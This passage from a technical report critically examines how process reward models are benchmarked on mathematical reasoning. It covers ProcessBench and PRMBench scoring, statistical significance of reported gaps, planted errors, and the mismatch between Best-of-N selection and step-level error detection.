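
The 22-point difference reflects more than voting, because the voted result uses random sampling as well as eight answers instead of one. Zheng and colleagues do not report single sampled answers for the open models, so the two effects can't be separated. QwQ's accuracy drops under greedy decoding on both flawed and clean solutions, which looks more like a failure to answer than a bias towards one answer. A likely cause is that models of this kind can get stuck repeating themselves under greedy decoding and never reach a verdict. If so, one sampled answer might recover much of the difference.

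Voting made some models worse, partly because votes for an error can be split among several steps, while "no error" is a single option. Suppose three of the eight answers are "no error", two are step 1, two are step 2 and one is step 3. "No error" wins the vote, even though five of the eight answers say there is an error. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's results on OlympiadBench fit this pattern. Voting raised its acceptance of clean solutions from 41.6% to 92.0% and cut its accuracy on flawed ones from 20.9% to 12.0%. One remedy would be to vote first on whether there is an error, and then on where it is.

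Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, accepted fewer clean solutions after voting. Voting removes random mistakes but not those the model makes in most of its attempts. A score for a prompted critic therefore means little unless the paper also gives the number of samples and the decoding method. Researchers can also prompt a critic to judge the whole solution at once or one step at a time, and Hard2Verify compares the two approaches.

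### How large a gap has to be

The 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench are a sample. Another 400 of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, and a standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For balanced F1, with $n_a$ flawed and $n_b$ clean solutions, the standard approximation is

$$SE(F) \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{2b^2}{(a+b)^2}\right)^2\frac{a(1-a)}{n_a} + \left(\frac{2a^2}{(a+b)^2}\right)^2\frac{b(1-b)}{n_b}}$$

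For the PRM with a balanced F1 of 68.2 on GSM8K, the standard error is 3.5 points for accuracy on flawed solutions and 1.5 points for accuracy on clean ones. The formula weights these standard errors by about 0.82 and 0.26, which gives the F1 a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of about 62.5 to 74.

The same PRM's scores on the three larger subsets have standard errors of 1.8 to 1.9 points, and its average of 56.5 has a standard error of about 1.1. GSM8K contributes almost half of the variance in that average because its 400 solutions get the same weight as the 1,000 in each of the other subsets.

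Comparing two verifiers is more complicated because both judge the same solutions. Both will probably get an easy solution right, so having more easy solutions in the sample raises both scores and has little effect on the difference. On the flawed GSM8K solutions, for example, Skywork-PRM-7B finds 128 errors and the PRM trained on PRM800K finds 110. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 102 solutions, split 60 to 42, and the lead of 18 would be 1.8 standard errors. If exactly one were right on only 40 solutions, split 29 to 11, the same lead would be 2.8 standard errors. The published tables give each verifier's accuracies but not these counts, so the smallest significant gap can only be estimated by assuming how often exactly one verifier is right. The table shows this estimate at the usual 95% level for two verifiers of roughly this quality.

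| Score compared | Standard error of one score | Gap needed if mistakes are independent | Gap needed if scores correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K subset | 2.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| One of the larger subsets | 1.8 to 1.9 | about 5 | about 3.6 |
| Average of four subsets | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Several published gaps are too small to be meaningful by this standard. Skywork-PRM-7B's 2.6-point lead over the PRM800K model on GSM8K (70.8 against 68.2) is well within the noise. The averages of GPT-4o (61.9) and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (61.2) are effectively tied, as are those of the three Claude models in *LeanPRM*.

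The methods in both 2026 training papers that tuned on ProcessBench also have narrow leads. Nikulkov's method averages 44.9, 1.7 points above the best rival trained only on final answers (43.2). Jia and colleagues' method leads PQM by 2.1 points, which is about 1.3 standard errors if the two make independent mistakes and 1.8 if their scores correlate at 0.5. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual level only if the correlation were about 0.6 or more, and this calculation doesn't account for tuning on MATH. Their result is much stronger with a smaller base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the method averages 37.6 against 30.9 for the best rival and still leads by about six points without MATH.

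Studies that remove one component at a time often depend on small gaps as well. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, built a PRM that looks up similar problems and similar steps before it judges. It averages 65.8, compared with 65.0 when it looks up only problems and 59.9 when it looks up neither. Looking up problems clearly helps. The 0.8-point gain from also looking up steps could easily be chance, although Zhu and colleagues describe step lookup as crucial on the harder subsets.

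Large differences exceed sampling error under any reasonable assumption. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without labels, and it beat the untrained judge built on the same model by about 11 points on average. QwQ's scores differ by 22 points between decoding methods, which is also far beyond sampling error.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test solutions. Retraining the same PRM with a different random seed would also change its score. Jia and colleagues replaced 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the correct solutions in one training set with flawed ones still labelled correct. The average scores were 64.3, 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 62.0, respectively. The small rise at 15% is presumably noise from the test, the training or both.

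### Weighted accuracy and near misses

Zhu and colleagues add a second measure because the flawed and clean groups differ in size. It is the mean of the two accuracies weighted by group size, which is the same as pooled accuracy. This is easy to understand, but it depends on the proportion of clean solutions. A verifier that accepted every solution would score 48% on GSM8K and 24% on Omni-MATH.

Several of Zhu and colleagues' published values also disagree with the group sizes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GSM8K they give 54.4%, but 225 out of 400 is 56.3%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on Omni-MATH they give 55.6% instead of 34.8%. On OlympiadBench, the mistakes put Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly ahead of QwQ, 59.8% to 59.2%, when it should be about two points behind. ProcessBench groups solutions by whether the experts found an error, but Zhu and colleagues describe the groups as solutions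 with wrong and right final answers.

Weighted accuracy can reverse a ranking even without such mistakes. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o has a higher balanced F1 than the PRM800K model (51.4 against 50.7) but a lower weighted accuracy (50.1% against 53.2%). The order changes because GPT-4o finds more errors (45.8% against 35.7%) but accepts far fewer clean solutions (58.4% against 87.3%).

Neither measure is right for every purpose, because a user's mix of flawed and correct solutions will differ from the mix in ProcessBench. If a share p of the user's solutions are flawed, the expected accuracy is pa + (1−p)b, where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b is the accuracy on correct ones. With one flawed solution in ten, and the same accuracies as on OlympiadBench, GPT-4o would be right 57% of the time and the PRM 82%. Readers can do this calculation for their own case only if a paper publishes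 both accuracies, not just the balanced F1.

All of these measures give no credit for a near miss. In the cos 568° solution, a verifier that flags step 3 instead of step 2 gets no more credit than one that accepts the whole solution. A flag at step 3 works as well as one at step 2 for rejecting the solution, but anyone who cuts the solution off just before the flagged step and continues from there will keep the error.

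The published accuracies do not show how common near misses are. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted almost none of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, so it presumably flagged nearly all the flawed ones too. It named the right step in 32.0% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random, so it has some ability to locate errors despite its score of 1.6. In the other 68%, the steps it named could be mostly one step off or mostly far from the error.

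Experts also disagree by one step, as Yeadon and colleagues' physics annotators often did. In ProcessBench, about a fifth of the flawed solutions needed all five experts to settle the label, and on those a verifier may lose credit for an answer that one of the experts also gave. To separate near misses from other failures, a benchmark could also report the share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags anywhere and the share that it flags within one step of the label. Anyone with the verifier's raw answers can calculate both without new annotation.

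## PRMBench: errors written into correct solutions

ProcessBench labels show where a solution first goes wrong, but not what kind of mistake it is. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, which sorts errors by type. They had GPT-4o write mistakes into correct solutions rather than collecting mistakes that models had made. The benchmark has 6,216 items, with every step labeled, for a total of 83,456 labels.

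### From a correct solution to a flawed one

The correct solutions come from PRM800K's training and test sets. For each item, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one type of error. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or alter the question. It returned the new solution, a list of the steps that were now wrong, and a reason. The step labels came from that list. An automatic filter then removed outputs that broke the format rules.

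The code repository of PRMBench (2025) prints one item in full. Three pencils and an eraser cost 124 cents, five pencils and an eraser cost 182 cents, and the problem asks for the price of a pencil. The original solution subtracts one equation from the other and gets 29 cents. GPT-4o's version is supposed to be circular. Shortened, and with prices in cents, it goes like this:

1. Call the prices p and e.
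2. Then 3p + e = 124 and 5p + e = 182.
3. Assume that a pencil costs 29 cents, and check this.
4. The first equation becomes 3 × 29 + e = 124.
5. So e = 37. Now check the second equation.
6. 5 × 29 + 37 = 182.
7. The check confirms that a pencil costs 29 cents.

The labels mark steps 3, 4 and 5 as wrong and the others as correct. Yet every statement is true, and guessing and checking is a legitimate way to solve these two linear equations, because only one pair of prices fits both. The solution's weakness is that it doesn't explain where the guess came from. Even if that counts as an error, it is hard to see why step 5 should be labeled wrong when step 6, which finishes the same check, is labeled correct.

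Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the items. They judged over 92% to be correctly modified and over 98% to be different from the original. If the unchecked items are similar, up to about 500 items in the benchmark have a faulty modification. The volunteers were instructed to check whether the new solution was plausible, whether it was definitely wrong and whether the error matched its category. They were not asked to check whether GPT-4o had listed the right steps, so the 92% is weak evidence that individual step labels are accurate.

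### The nine categories

Eight of the nine categories contain planted errors and have 750 to 758 items each. The ninth has 165 items and no errors. The examples in the table are from published items.

| Group | Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | A step adds nothing | Repeats a division that an earlier step already did |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | The reasoning assumes what it should derive | Assumes that a pencil costs 29 cents, then checks it |
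| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A step contradicts known facts or the problem | Adds a 10% fee that the problem never mentions |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step contradicts another step | Uses x² = x − 1 after finding x² = x + 1 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A step applies a rule where it does not hold | Replaces x³ with the cube root of x |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A step states something false with great confidence | "Corrects" a right answer of 1,250 to 12,500 |
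| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A step ignores a necessary condition | Accepts x = −2 in a problem that contains √(x − 3) |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A step looks right but is subtly false | Applies the mean value theorem to a function with three outputs |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Nothing | Solves the problem correctly by another route |

The soundness categories overlap. Song and colleagues define an empirical error as one that contradicts the facts, and define domain inconsistency and overconfidence as special cases of this. Their domain example could also go in the empirical category, since x³ equals the cube root of x only when x is −1, 0 or 1. Small differences between a verifier's scores in these categories may therefore reflect how GPT-4o worded the errors more than what the verifier can detect.

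### PRMScore

Song and colleagues score steps, not whole solutions. They calculate an ordinary F1 for correct steps and another for wrong steps, and add the two with weights:

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1\,F1_{\text{wrong}} + w_2\,F1_{\text{correct}}$$

*PRMBench* says that the weights were chosen to separate the models as much as possible, but its appendix on evaluation doesn't give the values. In the detailed results, every model's PRMScore is the plain average of the two F1s, so both weights are ½. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical reasoning that uses PRMScore, also gives ½ for each.

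For a small example, take 100 steps, of which 84 are correct and 16 wrong, about the same proportions as in PRMBench. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 of the correct steps and flags 6 of the wrong ones. It has then wrongly flagged 4 steps and wrongly accepted 10:

$$F1_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 4 + 10} = 92.0\%$$

$$F1_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2 \times 6}{2 \times 6 + 4 + 10} = 46.2\%$$

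The PRMScore is the average, 69.1. This would have been the top score in the original paper, even though the verifier misses 10 of the 16 errors.

A verifier that accepts all 100 steps gets an F1 of 91.3 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a PRMScore of 45.7. Accepting everything scores 0 under balanced F1. Flagging 16 of the 100 steps at random gives an expected PRMScore of about 50, so scores near 50 show almost no ability to find errors.

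These baselines also depend on the share of wrong steps. In PRMBench-STEM, an extension to physics, chemistry and biology, about 37% of steps are wrong, and a verifier that accepts every step scores only about 39. A PRMScore from one dataset therefore can't be compared directly with one from another, let alone with a balanced F1 from ProcessBench. PRMScore also gives credit for every wrong step a verifier flags, not only the first.

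### The scores, then and since

The table gives some of the original results from 2025. The last column is the harmonic mean of the accuracies in the two columns before it, calculated for this report to show what a balanced score for steps would look like.

| Verifier | PRMScore | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 83.8 | not given | not given | not given |
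| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.8 | 89.0% | 49.8% | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 93.8% | 38.7% | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 82.9% | 58.2% | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 95.4% | 30.6% | 46.3 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.7 |

The trained 72-billion-parameter PRM is slightly ahead of GPT-4o on PRMScore, but GPT-4o is almost 14 points ahead on the harmonic mean because it catches far more of the errors. The PRM's lead on PRMScore also depends on the two worked examples that Song and colleagues put in GPT-4o's prompt. Without them, GPT-4o scored 68.1, practically level with the PRM.

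The human score is rough as well. Three volunteers labelled 450 items, 50 from each category, and each volunteer took three categories, so the score for any one category comes from a single person. The human score is still well above every model's. It also suggests that a perfect score is unrealistic, since some of the volunteers' apparent mistakes may be errors in GPT-4o's labels.

Later verifiers have closed about half of the gap. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, reached 67.7 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM that predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to score the step. *GPRM* (2026) reports 72.9 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The highest score appears to be 76.5, which the results site Wizwand lists for DeepSeek-R1 with a method called DG-PRM, dated July 2025. The general models in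 the *GPRM* comparison are older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so it is unclear how a frontier model from 2026 would do. GPT-5.4 scores 75.4 on *MedPRMBench*, but that benchmark has different items.

Model size matters less than one might expect, partly because training labels matter so much. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 80,000 solutions with different step labels. Monte Carlo labels gave a PRMScore of 38.8. Labels based on how much each step raised a model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones gave 58.8, and mixing in some Monte Carlo labels raised this to 60.7. But a verifier that accepted every step would score higher than 38.8, so a badly placed threshold may partly explain that low score.

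### Two scores for one Skywork model

Thresholds may also explain why the original paper has two PRMScores for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 in the main results and 36.2 in a table about bias. Song and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it does not appear in the repository's update log.

The 36.2 looks like an old result left in by mistake. The PRMBench leaderboard gives the same figure, along with 41.2 for circular logic and 36.7 for empirical soundness. The paper's detailed tables still give those two category scores, but its main table gives 62.8 and 69.4.

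The two scores may differ because the threshold changed, though this is only a guess. In the table with the lower score, the PRM accepts 30.1% of correct steps and flags 79.7% of wrong ones. In the detailed results that match the higher score, it accepts 88.5% and flags 42.7%. Lowering the threshold would shift both figures this way, and the Skywork PRMs' scores have no natural cut-off. If the guess is right, changing the threshold alone moved the PRM from second-last on the leaderboard to within half a point of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Pala and colleagues copied the lower score, 36.2, into their own comparison, which makes Skywork's PRM look much worse than it probably is.

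### Accepting too much, or disagreeing about redundancy?

Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs are biased towards accepting steps. One of their examples, ReasonEval-7B, accepts 95.5% of correct steps but flags only 21.2% of wrong ones. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepts 95.0% of correct steps and flags only 13.0% of wrong ones. The Math-Shepherd PRM is an exception, accepting only 51.5% of correct steps and flagging 61.1% of wrong ones.

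Because 84% of steps are correct, a verifier that can't tell whether a step is right will make fewer mistakes by accepting it, so some bias towards acceptance is reasonable. But this can't fully explain the bias of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, because its results vary too much by category. It flags 64.1% of the wrong steps in the overconfidence category, 24.1% in the missing-condition category and 5.4% in the redundancy category.

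PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors, which is strange because Song and colleagues themselves say that redundancy affects only efficiency and clarity, not correctness. In their example, GPT-4o adds two steps to a solution that converts lire to dollars. The added steps repeat a division and a multiplication to confirm the results, and PRMBench labels both as errors even though the calculations are right. None of ProcessBench's four kinds of error covers redundancy, so an annotator following its guide would presumably accept these steps.

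PRMs trained on human labels have often learned the opposite rule, that redundant steps are acceptable. Pala and colleagues interpret PRM800K's neutral label as meaning that a step has no error but is not the best one. A PRM that learns to treat neutral steps as correct will therefore accept redundant ones. Song and colleagues suggest training on fewer neutral steps. The prompted critics had an advantage because they were told to give each step a separate redundancy score. Even so, GPT-4o flagged a third of the correct steps in the redundancy category, along with 70.4% of the redundant ones.

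PRMBench is also inconsistent in how it labels steps that check an answer. One of its multi-solution items is a longer answer to the pencil problem, written by the reasoning model QwQ. After the answer finds the price, four steps substitute the prices back into the equations. Those steps count as correct because the multi-solution category has no wrong steps, but a similar check in the redundancy category counts as an error.

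Gemini 2.0 Thinking, a general model, scores higher overall than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained PRM, because of simplicity, where Gemini averages 66.2 and the PRM 54.6. On the soundness categories, the 72B PRM averages 73.9, ahead of Gemini (71.8) and GPT-4o (70.9), and even the 7B version averages 71.0. The difference in simplicity matters to a developer who wants shorter reasoning. For one who only wants to know whether a proof is right, the soundness average is probably a better guide than the overall score.

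### Planted against natural errors

Planting errors provides enough examples of mistakes that are rare in ordinary solutions, where a natural sample might contain too few to measure. PRMBench has about 750 items for each kind of error, all built from the same pool of solutions, so differences in problem difficulty affect comparisons between categories less. Planting errors is also much cheaper than having experts label every solution, as ProcessBench did.

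The main drawback is that the planted errors can be unrealistic. When a model makes a real mistake, it usually continues without acknowledging it, as Qwen2-7B-Instruct did in the cos 568° solution. GPT-4o's text sometimes reveals that an error was planted. The published example for step consistency contains a step that begins "Incorrectly substitute", which a verifier could flag without doing any algebra. Another item ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". Song and colleagues do not report how many items contain such clues, but searching the dataset for similar phrases would at least give a minimum count.

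Even with those items removed, GPT-4o's sentences may still differ in style from the PRM800K text around them, and a verifier could detect the difference. GPT-4o might also recognise its own errors more easily than other models do, though any such advantage was too small to put it ahead of Gemini 2.0 Thinking. Because each category has the same number of items, the overall score does not reflect how often models make each kind of mistake.

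PRM rankings change between planted and natural errors. Pala and colleagues' PRM beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, 67.7 to 65.5, but loses to it on ProcessBench, 69.5 to 73.5. The change may not be due to how realistic the errors are, because the two PRMs score almost the same on soundness (70.8 and 71.0), and most of the first PRM's lead on PRMBench comes from the simplicity categories, which ProcessBench does not test. In Song and colleagues' main comparison, PRMScore also had almost no correlation with how well PRMs picked the best of eight solutions.

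*ToolPRMBench*, a benchmark for models that use software tools, includes both kinds of test. One set of cases isolates single-step errors, and the other comes from failures in complete runs. A verifier that does well on the first set and badly on the second can recognise an error in isolation but probably struggles with realistic runs.

Pandit and colleagues point out a separate problem, the leak from PRM800K. It may be serious, because GPT-4o often left the original steps around an error unchanged. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results because of the leak.

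The published scores don't suggest a large advantage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on PRM800K, scores 58.3, seven points less than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on automatic labels. Pala and colleagues' PRM scores 65.0 when trained on PRM800K alone and 67.7 with extra data from another source. But these PRMs differ in too many ways for their scores to rule out a benefit of a few points. A better test would compare each PRM's scores on items from PRM800K's training and test sets. The item identifiers may make this easy, since the pencil problem's identifier includes "prm_test".

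## When picking good answers and finding bad steps disagree

Many uses of a verifier do not require it to locate errors. For example, a developer can sample N solutions to a problem, score each with the verifier and keep the highest-scoring one. The verifier's Best-of-N score is the share of problems for which the kept solution has the right final answer. Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly tested PRMs this way because the test needs only an answer key.

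A process reward model (PRM) can do well at picking good answers and still be poor at finding errors. The best-known evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments comparing sources of step labels.

### The Best-of-8 experiments

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, which ranged from grade-school to Olympiad level. A PRM scored every step, and each solution's score was the product of its step scores.

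Majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and needs no verifier, was right on 66.2% of problems, averaged over the seven sets. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of problems. This figure, called pass@8, is the upper limit for any method that picks one of the eight, so perfect selection would beat majority voting by only 8.5 points.

The team then trained four 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different step labels and tested each one on both tasks.

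| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the order on Best-of-8 is the reverse of the order on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples is the best at picking answers and the worst at finding errors. None of the four beats majority voting.

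The evidence for the reversal is much weaker on Best-of-8. The Monte Carlo PRM leads the human-labelled one by 1.0 point there, and most of that lead comes from Minerva Math, a small test set of 272 problems, where it gets about 13 more right. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. In an earlier trial, the team trained one PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels and another on soft ones. The hard-label PRM scored 65.5 on Best-of-8 and the soft-label PRM scored 64.4, compared with 64.9 for the human-labelled PRM. Both Monte Carlo PRMs scored 40.2 on ProcessBench.

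The safer conclusion is that Best-of-8 scores barely reflect differences that are obvious on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data scores 28 points lower at finding errors than the one trained on human-labelled data. The two score 69.5 and 69.4 on Best-of-8 with solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator. They score 54.9 and 55.2 with 64 solutions per problem from the smaller generator, on a different mix of test sets.

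### What a Monte Carlo label measures

A Monte Carlo label depends on a step only through v, the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from there. With eight continuations, the hard label is 1 with probability

$$1-(1-v)^8$$

Suppose a step in an Olympiad solution is correct, but the completer can finish the problem from there only one time in ten. Then v = 0.1, and the step gets a label of 0 with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A wrong step from which the completer recovers one time in ten also has v = 0.1, so it has the same chance of each label, including a 57% chance of being labeled 1.

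Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts v a value model, to distinguish it from a PRM. Sampling more continuations would make the estimate of v more precise, but v would still be the wrong quantity for finding errors.

The results on hard problems fit this account. On ProcessBench's OlympiadBench subset, the PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples accepts only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels for the same examples accepts 97.1%. A PRM trained on many correct steps labelled 0 on hard problems would be too strict in this way. On GSM8K, where the completer rarely fails, the Monte Carlo PRM has the highest F1 of the four, 74.0. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts 93.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, so Monte Carlo labels do not always make a PRM too strict. In 2026, Lee and colleagues also found that the scores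 of a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels hardly separated correct steps from incorrect ones. That PRM averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench.

For picking answers, a prediction of success is closer to what the user wants, and at the last step the label records whether the answer is right. But multiplying the step scores can give a sound solution to a hard problem a low score. Suppose the estimated chances of success after its five steps are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The product is about 0.06, even though the last estimate gives the answer a 100% chance of being right. The early estimates are low because the problem is hard, and multiplying them counts that difficulty several times.

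Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last step's score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum of all step scores for other PRMs. The results in their appendix give this mixed support. For three publicly released Monte Carlo PRMs, the last step's score does slightly worse than the product: 64.1 against 64.2, 63.9 against 64.2, and 63.1 against 64.9.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

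Zhang and colleagues first point to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-N gives these full credit, but a good PRM should score them low. They hand-checked right-answer solutions from their generator and found that errors became more common as the problems got harder, as in ProcessBench.

A strict PRM can penalize a right answer reached through flawed reasoning without losing points. If one of eight solutions to the robe problem correctly halves the 2 bolts and another subtracts one, both reach the right answer, so a strict PRM gets the same credit for picking the sound one. It loses points only when it ranks a wrong-answer solution above every right-answer one. This is most likely on hard problems, where the only right answer among the eight may come from flawed reasoning.

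The team also argues that weak PRMs accept these lucky solutions, which inflates their Best-of-N scores. It tested this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Every publicly available PRM except the team's own found the error less than half the time, averaged over the four subsets. These averages are rough because the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, averages 27.8% but found the error in only 86 of the 521 solutions, or 16.5%.

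A PRM could score low here simply because it is bad at finding errors of any kind. Subtracting the solutions with right answers from the full ProcessBench results gives the detection rate for solutions with wrong answers. Each cell shows the share of errors found when the final answer is right, followed by the share found when it is wrong.

| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
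| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 9.6% / 20.6% | 4.3% / 8.4% | 1.2% / 5.4% |
| Trained on PRM800K | 50.0% / 47.6% | 31.7% / 37.0% | 28.2% / 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1% / 68.0% | 48.4% / 58.0% | 56.0% / 54.8% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is at least about twice as likely to find an error when the final answer is wrong as when it is right. For the other two PRMs, whether the answer is right makes little difference except on OlympiadBench. This is good evidence that the Monte Carlo PRM partly judges the answer instead of the steps. Its training would encourage this, since a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer is usually labeled correct.

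The remaining explanation is that some PRMs often rank solutions by their answers. When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, one very low step score can decide the ranking. In four of the PRMs that the Qwen team examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If the position were random, the figure for a ten-step solution would be 10%. The share was much lower for the team's own PRMs.

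Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the practice of optimising PRMs for Best-of-N. They did not test this by comparing a PRM before and after such tuning, and the training labels alone could produce the same pattern. A wrong final answer always gets a Monte Carlo label of 0, while earlier steps may still have some chance of leading to a correct answer.

An outcome reward model gives the clearest evidence that Best-of-N depends little on checking steps. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scores 68.9 on Best-of-8, almost the same as the 69.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model. On ProcessBench, the outcome model scores 38.9 and the process model scores 78.3.

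### False acceptances cost more in Best-of-N

The two tests also weigh mistakes differently. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives the Best-of-N accuracy of a simple verifier that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions that are right, and suppose that the verifier accepts a share u of the right ones and v of the wrong ones. It then accepts a share q = pu + (1 − p)v overall. If the developer picks at random among the accepted solutions, or among all N when there are none, the chance of a right answer is

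$$\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\frac{pu}{q} + (1-q)^N\,\frac{p(1-u)}{1-q}$$

With N = 8 and half of the solutions right, a verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones picks a right answer 75% of the time. One that accepts 70% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones picks a right answer 86% of the time. Balanced F1, applied to the same accept-or-reject decisions, is 78.8 for both. Rejecting a right solution does little harm in Best-of-8 because there is usually another to pick, whereas accepting a wrong one can directly produce a wrong answer. The formula assumes independent samples and a single level of difficulty, so it overstates what real verifiers achieve, but the difference between the two kinds of error would remain.

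### Consensus filtering

The Qwen team addressed this with consensus filtering. Of the 860,000 examples, the team trained only on the roughly 40% for which the Monte Carlo method and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on the first error.

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the filtered examples did much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. On Best-of-8, the three hardly differed. At this scale, filtering made the training set smaller but did not make the PRM clearly better than one trained on the judge's labels alone. Filtering also did not save labelling work, because the team needed both labels for every example to decide which ones to discard.

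Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterwards. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues repeated the filtering procedure on 3 million examples and kept 1.5 million. They suggest that noise had hidden the difference. Both scores fell as they raised the cut-off for the hard label, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed.

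The filter removes many misleading examples of right answers reached through wrong steps, but it supplies few correctly labelled ones. The Monte Carlo method usually finds no error in such a solution. If the judge finds the error, the two disagree and the solution is discarded. If the judge misses it, the solution stays in the training data, labelled as clean. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the team trained on filtered data, nevertheless finds 290 of the 521 errors in ProcessBench's right-answer solutions. It presumably learned to recognise errors from wrong-answer solutions and applied that to the others.

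This PRM scores 67.6 on Best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, ahead of GPT-4o on ProcessBench but behind o1-mini. The 72-billion-parameter version scores 69.3 and 78.3, the highest of any PRM in the comparison on both tests, so being strict about steps need not make a PRM worse at picking answers. But the smaller PRM loses its advantage over majority voting when the solutions come from the 72-billion-parameter generator, scoring 69.9 against 70.2 for voting.

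### PRMBench and the narrow range of Best-of-N scores

Song and colleagues compared the two abilities in seven PRMs from different groups. Each PRM picked among eight solutions per problem, sampled from QwQ-32B-Preview, on MATH and OlympiadBench. They then compared the PRMs' ranking on this task with their ranking by PRMScore, using Somers' D, which is the share of PRM pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The result was −0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

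Seven PRMs make only 21 pairs. In the published averages, the two tests rank 10 pairs in the same order and 10 in opposite orders, and one pair has tied PRMScores. PRMBench's unusual treatment of redundant steps does not explain the result, because ranking the PRMs by the soundness categories alone gives 10 pairs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders.

A bigger problem is that the Best-of-8 scores run only from 72.7 to 75.1, while the PRMScores run from 47.0 to 65.5. On OlympiadBench, the best and worst PRMs differ by 1.8 points in Best-of-8 score. If two PRMs get different results on a tenth of the 675 problems in the usual version of that set, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 1.2 points. Much of the Best-of-8 ranking could therefore be chance, which would limit how strongly it can correlate with the PRMScores.

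The baseline also seems wrong, or is at least unexplained. Majority voting scores 56.1 on the two sets, almost 17 points below the worst PRM, whereas none of the four PRMs in the Qwen team's label experiments beat voting. The voting code may have counted equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as different. The comparison also omits the accuracy of a solution picked at random, so it is hard to tell whether any of the PRMs helped.

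The same paper's appendix has a larger comparison of 13 PRMs on four test sets. Somers' D is +0.28, although the Best-of-8 scores still span only 1.8 points. For 13 general models used as judges on 800 problems, Somers' D is −0.15. With so few models, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

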